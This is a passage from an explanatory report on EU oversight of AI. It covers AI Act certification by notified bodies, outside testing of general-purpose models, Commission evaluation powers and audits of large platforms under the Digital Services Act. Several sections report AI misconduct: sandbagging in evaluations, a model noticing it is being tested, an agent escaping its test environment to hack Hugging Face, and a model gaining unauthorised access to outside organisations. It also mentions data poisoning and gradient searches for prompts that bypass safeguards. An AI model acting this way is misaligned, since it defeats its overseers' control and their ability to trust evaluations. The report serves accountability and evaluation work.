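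This restriction may do little harm when testers are counting false matches, since they can run the software without seeing its parameters. It matters more for hidden faults. For example, someone might have tampered with the training data so that the software never recognises a person who wears a certain pattern on their glasses. Ordinary tests would miss this unless a tester happened to try that pattern. Inspecting the parameters might help, though the fault could still be hard to find. But the auditor must first argue that other methods are insufficient, which is difficult when those methods have revealed nothing suspicious.

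### The certificate and what happens afterwards

If the AI system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and states any conditions. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the provider must enter in the EU database the certificate's number and expiry date, the notified body's name or identification number, and a scanned copy of the certificate. Annex VII requires the notified body to send its detailed reasons to the provider, but does not require it to publish them.

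If the software fails the examination, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the supplier has to retrain the system before applying again. For example, if the station's supplier had a serious shortage of photographs of one group, it would have to retrain the system and could not just raise the alert threshold.

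A certificate lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III, which includes biometrics, and five years for AI in the products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. The supplier can ask for extensions of up to the same length, each after a re-assessment. A certificate issued for the station software in January 2028 would therefore expire by January 2032 unless the notified body extended it after a re-assessment.

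If the notified body finds before then that the software no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the supplier corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and there must be a way to appeal it.

The notified body looks for such problems mainly through periodic audits of the quality management system. The supplier has to let auditors into the places where it designs, develops and tests its software, and share all necessary information. Auditors may run additional tests on the certified system but do not have to, and Annex VII does not specify how often they must visit. The same legal procedure therefore covers both a body that audits the supplier every year and retests the software each time and one that comes less often and looks only at records.

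These visits take place at the supplier's premises, but the software may behave differently at the station, perhaps because the railway company has installed cheaper cameras. The auditor would learn of this through post-market monitoring, in which the supplier collects and reviews customers' experience with the software. A good auditor would check whether the supplier had received complaints about false matches and how it had responded. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

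### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. The supplier's duty to inform the notified body is wider, covering any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose and any such change the supplier discovers later. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

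A change can matter even if the model stays the same. Suppose the notified body assessed the station software with a watchlist of 1,000 people. With 100,000 travellers a day, the software makes 100 million comparisons a day and, at one false alert per million comparisons, produces 100 false alerts. If the supplier then lets its customers use watchlists of 10,000 people, the software makes a billion comparisons a day and, at the same error rate, produces about 1,000 false alerts.

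The supplier would have to report this change. If its original file covered only the shorter list, the notified body could reasonably treat the change as a substantial modification, because guards who face ten times as many false alerts may stop checking them carefully. If the supplier had planned for the longer list from the start and the body had assessed it, the change would not need a new assessment.

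If the supplier avoids new assessments by describing future retraining in its original documentation, the auditor has to approve a plan for versions that do not exist yet. A careful auditor would want the supplier to set limits in the plan, such as a maximum false match rate for every group, and to explain what it will do if a new version exceeds them.

### Why auditors need standards

The auditor has to decide whether data are "sufficiently representative", risks "acceptable" and accuracy "appropriate". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these words into test methods and, where experts can agree, numbers. According to the European Commission's request for AI standards, once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The auditor could then check the system against the standard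 instead of working out alone what "appropriate" means.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards together. They send each draft out for comment, in a stage called enquiry, before adopting and publishing a final version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it.

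As of early December 2026, only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appears to have completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its citation in October. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is still a draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue pages *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* show how far the cybersecurity and logging drafts have fallen behind schedule.

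| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Adopted 12 July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, over eight months late |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, over fifteen months late |

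For the station's supplier, EN 18286 mainly changes the audit of the company, although CEN-CENELEC wrote that the standard "changes everything". *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes how the October 2025 draft turned Article 17 into specific controls on governance, documentation and evidence. An auditor can check these controls one by one.

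But following EN 18286 would not let the supplier avoid the notified body. A biometric provider can choose internal control only if it applies standards for the Act's requirements on the system itself, and EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is not one of those requirements. The notified body would also have no cited standard for false matches when it assessed the system.

### What an auditor does without them

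If a provider does not fully apply harmonised standards, Article 17 requires it to document how it will meet the requirements instead, and the notified body starts from that explanation. Under Article 9, the provider must also test its system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. The notified body then has to judge both whether the thresholds are reasonable and whether the system meets them.

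Suppose the supplier decided that no group's false match rate should be more than four times any other's. The software passes with a threefold gap. The auditor may consider the limit too lax, but the Act does not set a stricter one. The auditor could point out that the railway company's contract allows only a twofold gap. It could also point out that competing products do better, which is relevant because the Act tells providers to take account of the state of the art. These are good arguments, but another notified body might not accept them.

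Existing guides help auditors organise their work more than reach a verdict. The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, turns the requirements into questions, such as whether the provider used high-quality data sets, but an auditor still has to decide what counts as high quality. *capAI* (2022), by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, sets out a procedure based on the draft Act that follows an AI system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It was meant to translate ethical principles into verifiable criteria. But it partly measures whether an organisation lives up to values it defined for itself, so it cannot show that those values are demanding enough.

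The technical report on AI conformity assessment in iTeh Standards' catalogue also treats data quality and measurement as technical challenges, and identifies gaps in existing certification schemes. A planned standard, prEN 18285, should make assessments more consistent. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests products, expects it to give notified bodies a sequence of checks and the types of evidence to collect for each requirement. One body would then be less likely to ask for test results broken down by group when another does not, though they could still disagree about how large a difference between groups to accept.

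A standard could settle that disagreement, but the people who write it would then be deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. Jacobs and colleagues note that experts still dispute whether technical standards can capture fundamental rights at all, and whether the process for writing standards is transparent and democratic enough. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. Her notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), calls on the Commission to make the process more open. This would at least let outsiders see who argued for a particular limit and why.

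### Products that escaped the company audit

Annex VII combines an audit of the company with an examination of the system, but Jacobs and colleagues found that many procedures in product law leave out the company audit. Annex VII closely resembles module H1, one of the EU's standard product procedures, but among the laws they mapped, only those on lifts and cableways offer that module. They found no compulsory audit or surveillance of the quality management system in several others:

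- Module B, in which a notified body examines the design or a sample of the product.
- Module C, in which the manufacturer itself ensures that later units match the approved type.
- Module F, in which a notified body verifies the finished products.
- Module G, in which a notified body verifies a single unit.

If the maker of the ride-on toy car with AI that brakes before obstacles needs a notified body, toy law prescribes modules B and C together. Under the 2024 wording of Article 43, the body would have examined the car and its AI, and could have demanded data and further tests. But it would not have had to check how the company tests software updates or responds when parents report that the car failed to brake. Jacobs and colleagues also warned that such procedures might miss systems that grow more biased over time because their outputs influence the data they learn from.

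The 2026 amendment addresses much of this criticism. Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the quality management system for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, applying point 3 of Annex VII, on the company audit, and point 5, on later surveillance. It also keeps the older rules on access to data, further tests, access to the model and retraining. The notified body for the toy car would therefore have to examine the maker's procedures and return for periodic audits. Some manufacturers will face a kind of audit that their product law never required, so the change is larger than the "technical correction" lawmakers called it.

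For products, however, the amendment leaves out point 4.7 of Annex VII, under which a provider must report changes that could affect compliance. The toymaker must tell the notified body about changes to its quality management system, but its duty to report a change to the braking software depends on toy law and on the Act's general rule about substantial modifications.

Manufacturers also keep the option of avoiding the notified body by applying harmonised standards, and the AI standards they must apply to do so need not cover Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Once those standards exist, a toymaker using this option would still need such a system, but presumably no outsider would have to audit it before sale.

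Machinery is the largest remaining gap. The new Article 43(3) covers only Section A, and the same amendment moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 17, but the amendment does not carry over the audits in Annex VII. According to Jacobs and colleagues' mapping, a manufacturer whose machine relies on a self-evolving AI safety function can choose modules B and C. The manufacturer must involve a notified body, but neither module requires that body to audit the quality management system or to check the machine again after the sale, when the AI may have changed.

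## How do outside evaluators test general-purpose AI models?

Notified bodies check products such as lifts and face-recognition systems against the use their makers intended, but a large language model has no single intended use. The same model can write a school newsletter, operate a company's computers or explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and its developer may not know how well it does any of these until somebody tests it. The AI Act therefore provides no notified body or certificate for general-purpose models. It requires providers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice adds testers from outside the company.

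The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement that the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and listed ways for the Commission to prevent this, including raising the threshold.

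### From a duty to test to outside testing

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The article does not mention outside testers, but the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", which seems to leave the choice to the provider.

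The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, leaves less choice. A provider that signs its Safety and Security chapter commits to having independent external evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks:

- The model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
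- The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks.
- The model manipulates large populations or powerful decision-makers.
- People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.

The outside tests are part of a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete, at a minimum, before putting the model on the market. The signatory also runs lighter tests during development, which don't require outside evaluators.

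Signing the chapter does not prove that a provider has obeyed the law, since *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Code is therefore weaker than a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. But a provider that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office by other adequate means that it meets Article 55, without an agreed text to point to.

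By August 2025, the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it never promised to use outside evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk on the EU market.

### How a test works

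To test whether a new model could break into a company's network, an outside team might build a mock network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and record how far it gets. The team would repeat the test many times, because the same model can get different results on different attempts. It would then read the records of failed attempts. Some failures show that the task was too hard for the model, but others come from a bug in the test software or from the model refusing to help.

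The team learns little about the model's ability from a refusal. Criminals may find wording that gets round the refusal or, if they can obtain the model, retrain it to comply. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could. Testers must also allow for sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose during a test.

The number of attempts can change a test's result. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking in on each independent attempt, a team that tries 5 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success. With 50 attempts, the chance rises to about 64 per cent. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts would almost certainly succeed, so a team with a small computing budget could report that the model is harmless when it isn't.

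Biological risks require a different method, because the danger often lies in what a person can do with the model's help. In a human uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. For example, 100 people with no laboratory training might attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, half with the model and half with only an internet search. If 30 of the 50 people with the model succeed and 20 of the 50 without it do, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points. This study alone could not show whether the model gives amateurs almost no help or a great deal.

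*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, from the research institute RAND, is written partly for outside evaluators. It covers uplift studies and benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), with suggestions for designing, implementing, running and documenting an evaluation. The Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible but does not prescribe a particular test for any of the four risks.

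Signatories decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to sell, by writing their own criteria for acceptable risk and judging the model against them. The outside team's work is an evaluation in the strict sense, because it only supplies evidence for the company's decision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers choose what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Readers could then at least see when two companies with the same test results had applied different limits.

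### Who qualifies, and what the company owes them

An outside evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in testing models. It must have appropriate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. For evaluation teams in general, Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
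- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The Code expects the team as a whole to combine subject expertise with experience in testing models. A virologist who has never tested a model may not notice that a badly worded prompt caused a failure, and a programmer may not know which laboratory steps amateurs usually fail at.

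These conditions cover skill and secrecy better than independence. The AI Office is developing a scoring system for qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying parts of the proposal, including its criteria for financial and management independence. Such independence is a delicate matter when the company being tested chooses the evaluator and usually pays it. The Office says the October report on the workshop represents its current view, which may change.

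Under Appendix 3.5, the company must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The information can include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and earlier test results. Like a notified body, an evaluator needs the training data to check whether the model was trained on the test.

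The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, but does not set this as a fixed minimum. In that time the team has to design or adapt its tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. A new method may need longer. The company must also provide enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering support to find software faults that make a model look less capable than it is.

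Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test useless for that model.

### Two ways to go without an outsider

A signatory does not need an outside evaluation of a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. On benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, or only negligibly higher. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

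This exemption makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of a model that outsiders have already tested, since testing it again would take up scarce evaluators' time for little gain. But the reference model, the one the new model is compared with, does not need to have been tested by outsiders. It can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published, or one that was itself exempt from outside testing but went through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In practice, the older models matter less over time, because a leading model of late 2026 is unlikely to score as low as one from early 2025.

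The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must have started its search early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still has none, it may proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The public call is only an example of a sufficient search, and the appendix does not specify what terms the signatory must offer. If a signatory offered a tiny budget and forbade evaluators to publish anything, and every qualified applicant withdrew, the AI Office could argue that the search was not genuine, but the exemption's wording would not settle whether it was.

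The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called more broadly for independent expert testing before deployment. The final text keeps outside testing before release as the rule and specifies what evaluators should receive. But its exemptions allow a model to be released legally without outside testing, even if the provider has signed and followed the chapter.

### How far inside the model an evaluator can look

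The Code calls for "adequate" access, with deeper access "as appropriate", but does not specify which tests need which kind. Evaluators can have roughly three levels of access to a model, and any level can be combined with access to documents and staff.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send prompts and read the answers | Whether the model completes a dangerous task when asked |
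| Some internals ("grey-box") | See raw output scores and written reasoning, or use a version with fewer safeguards | Whether a refusal conceals an ability, or the model suspects a test |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Inspect the parameters, activations and gradients | Signs of hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance |
| Documents and staff | Read training records and earlier results, and question developers | Whether the model trained on the test, or differs from the version on sale |

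Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. If certain activations reliably appear when a model recognises that it is being tested, an evaluator can look for them even when the model doesn't mention the test in its output. Gradients show how the model's output would change if someone slightly altered its parameters or input. An evaluator can use them to search for prompts that get past the model's safeguards, which is much faster than guessing.

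Evaluators who can only query a model are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than those with deeper access. Deeper access can also keep them from overestimating a model, for example by showing that it passed a test for a dangerous ability because it had seen the answers. But evaluators may learn less from three days of full access to the parameters than from two months of ordinary queries, so whether access is "adequate" depends on the time allowed as well as the access to the model and the information provided.

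Companies have reason to hesitate over outside testing, since anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the company's safeguards, and competitors would pay well for its training methods. Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), nevertheless consider outside assessment indispensable to managing the risks and count independence and varied methods among its benefits. They look to technical safeguards for remote testing that would protect both the evaluators' work and the company's model. In a simple arrangement, the parameters stay on the company's servers. The evaluator submits an analysis through a restricted interface and receives the activations it needs but cannot download the model. This arrangement still needs a way to prevent the company from reading the test questions as they pass through its servers.

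### What outside testers have found in 2026

Outside testers sometimes get far less time than the Code suggests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, describes testing by Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo received early versions of the model in late January, less than two weeks before release. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

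Apollo's refusal to give an assessment was more informative than the phrase "found no egregious misbehaviour", which does not mean that the model passed. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic may still have complied with the Code, since a company can use other evaluators for the same risk. The episode also shows why four weeks may be too short when the first results show that the planned tests will not work.

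Testing an AI model before release is not always safe, as two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

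An investigator needs records of a model's actions to reconstruct what it did in such a case. This is a practical reason to give outsiders access to logs as well as models. An outside evaluator who runs such tests could cause the same harm, so a competent evaluator needs a test environment that can contain the model, in addition to the good information security that the Code requires.

### When the AI Office tests a model itself

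The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on evaluators chosen by the company. Article 92 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows this for either of two purposes, after the Office consults the board of member state representatives. The Office can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code.

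Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and tools to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the work. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

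The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a company could watch the tests and work out what the authorities suspected. Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on a draft of the regulation, argued that writing the forms of access into the law would directly help the Commission detect systemic risks. The final list of forms of access is broad enough to cover all the levels in the table above.

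The rules on independence are more concrete than those in the Code. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable while most experienced evaluators have worked for the large AI companies. Experts declare their interests, and providers can object with reasons. The Commission can end an appointment if there is serious doubt about an expert's independence.

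| | Outside evaluation under the Code | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The provider | The Commission |
| When it happens | Normally before release | When the AI Office needs information or investigates a systemic risk |
| Access | "Adequate", with deeper access as appropriate | What the Commission's decision specifies, up to employee level or beyond |
| If the provider refuses | It breaks a voluntary commitment and may have trouble showing compliance | The Commission can fine it |

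Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The scientific panel is meant to help the AI Office know when to act. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for renewable terms of 24 months. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), most of them are academics, and the group's experience includes frontier AI and technical auditing. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

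The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model by simple majority. The alert must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the AI Office can then request documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which brings its provider under Article 55. Designation matters for a model that falls below the computing threshold but proves unexpectedly dangerous.

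The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop states that the AI Office's planned scoring system does not apply to panel members or to experts the Commission appoints under Article 92. Two groups of evaluators may therefore run very similar tests on the same model under different qualification rules.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, recalls a very cooperative approach before August, followed by an expectation of finished documentation. Boursorama's *IA : après une série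 d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests.

After the break-ins, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that AI providers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

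OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office thus asks about outside testing even though Article 55 does not mention it.

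The scientific panel also contributed questions. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Checking the answers may require examining the models or the logs. The AI Office does not appear to have opened an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026.

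OpenAI and Anthropic might also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act doesn't apply to testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market. They have a serious argument if an unreleased model escapes from a test, but a weaker one if the model is already on the market. The Code treats risk management during development as part of a provider's work. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope, so a court may eventually have to decide.

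Most outside evaluators now become involved near the end of a model's development, when the company has set a release date and is reluctant to change it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders would get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

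An evaluator embedded in a company could read incident records as they appear, test a model that the company uses only internally, and see whether staff postponed an awkward experiment until after the release. But someone who works with the same engineers for a year may begin to share their assumptions, so the AI Office is asking whether embedded evaluators should rotate and observe cooling-off periods. It also wants proposals on what they may publish, and on how a report should indicate that the company has removed material that affects the conclusions. Experts will discuss the proposals at an online workshop in January 2027.

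## What have compulsory audits of large online platforms shown?

Outside checks under the AI Act have hardly begun, but the largest online platforms have published audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) since late 2024. The DSA requires yearly audits of any platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The designated services include those of American, Chinese and European companies (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

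These audits cover much more than AI. But the companies rely on recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, so their auditors have had to decide how to examine an algorithm that changes often and produces different results for every user.

### What the Act requires

Under Article 37, which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the company pays for this audit. The auditor checks all the duties in Chapter III of the Act, along with any commitments the company has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Many of these duties concern customer service or paperwork. Five bear most directly on algorithms:

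- Article 27: explain the main parameters of the recommender system to users.
- Article 28: protect the privacy, safety and security of minors.
- Article 34: assess "systemic risks" from the service, including its algorithms.
- Article 35: take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 38: offer a recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user.

In the Digital Services Act, systemic risks are harms such as the spread of illegal content, damage to children's well-being and interference with elections. The AI Act uses the same term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

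The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) require the company to give the auditor access to its data, algorithmic systems and testing environments, and to provide staff who can explain them. On paper, this is more access than a notified body gets under the AI Act, which lets the body inspect a model only after it has exhausted other methods.

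The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the Commission defines as high but not absolute. Before starting, the auditor estimates how likely the service is to break each rule, how likely the company's own controls are to miss a problem, and how likely the audit is to miss it too. A video app with many teenage users and an age check that accepts any date of birth would need a much closer look at the protection of minors than a hotel-booking site.

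The auditor then reaches a conclusion on each duty:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor comments on its benchmarks or recommends improvements |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the company complied with everything else.

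If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report". It can reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The company must publish the audit within three months of completion, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex. The Commission can use the findings when it supervises the company, but it treats audits as one source of information among several.

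### How an auditor can test a recommender

The auditor must always test the company's internal controls and analyse evidence such as design documents and logs. The auditor must also test the algorithm itself when they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary. The Commission's examples include experiments in a simulated environment, data scraping from the live service and adversarial testing. For chat functions built on large language models, the auditor should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are.

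An auditor could test whether a video app's non-profiling option works by creating 200 accounts, watching only football on half of them and only cooking on the other half, and then selecting the option on all 200. If the football accounts still get far more football than the cooking accounts, the app is probably still using their viewing history. The auditor could also close the app and reopen it the next day to check whether the option is still selected.

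Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that campaigners had criticised Facebook and Instagram because their non-profiling option was "non-sticky", meaning the user's choice did not last. The platforms' auditor, the accounting firm EY, did not mention this as a problem.

Holznagel read most of the first audit reports and found no sign of broad testing. EY, which audited Facebook, reported that it had inspected "a submission" through the form for reporting illegal content and found that a confirmation went out automatically. One check may be enough if the software treats every submission alike, but it would probably miss a fault that occurs only on one type of phone.

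### Three rounds of results

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. EY audited YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

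In the second round, a year later, 23 services published audits. KPMG (2026), which has a stake in the subject as an auditor of several platforms, compared the conclusions on individual duties:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse. In the second round, the adult site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Another 19 services received negative opinions, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025.

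The two sets of figures are compatible because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor judged 50 duties and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the company would have less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a negative opinion. A negative opinion is therefore a poor guide to how badly a platform behaves. The cause could be a missing translation of the terms and conditions or a serious failure to protect children, and a reader has to check the conclusions on individual duties to find out which.

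KPMG interprets the fall in negative conclusions as clear progress. That may be right, but the second round included services that were not in the first. The percentages also add up to 100 without the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, so a platform's record can apparently improve when its auditor gives no conclusion on a duty the platform previously failed.

Companies were still publishing the third round of reports on 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that companies that had mostly described AI as an emerging threat in 2025 now considered generative AI across all kinds of harm. It also reported that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning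 and found the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

### EY's audit of YouTube

In the first-round report on YouTube, Google (2024) lists its own determinations of compliance with the Act. EY had to examine whether YouTube had in fact complied, much as an accountant examines a company's financial statements.

For recommender transparency, EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code, and concluded that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. For systemic risk, it inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and reasoning YouTube used to rate the probability and severity of each risk. It also read YouTube's account of how people might deliberately manipulate the service, and concluded that YouTube had assessed this appropriately.

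Some of this is valuable, because ordinary users cannot compare a published list of parameters with the code. But the list can be accurate even if the recommender steers a 14-year-old from one video about self-harm to the next. EY would have had to study what the system recommended to find that out, and Holznagel found little sign that it had. It is also unclear from the report whether EY questioned YouTube's scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

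EY disclaimed any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel argues that such suspicions are a reason to investigate. This seems right, because under the Commission's rules, auditors must test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar disclaimers.

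By Albert's count, X was the only service to receive a negative conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 in that round, and YouTube was not among the four services on which auditors withheld a conclusion. EY's conclusions on YouTube's risk assessment must therefore still have been positive, with or without comments. A reader who saw only those conclusions could easily believe that EY had vouched for the recommender.

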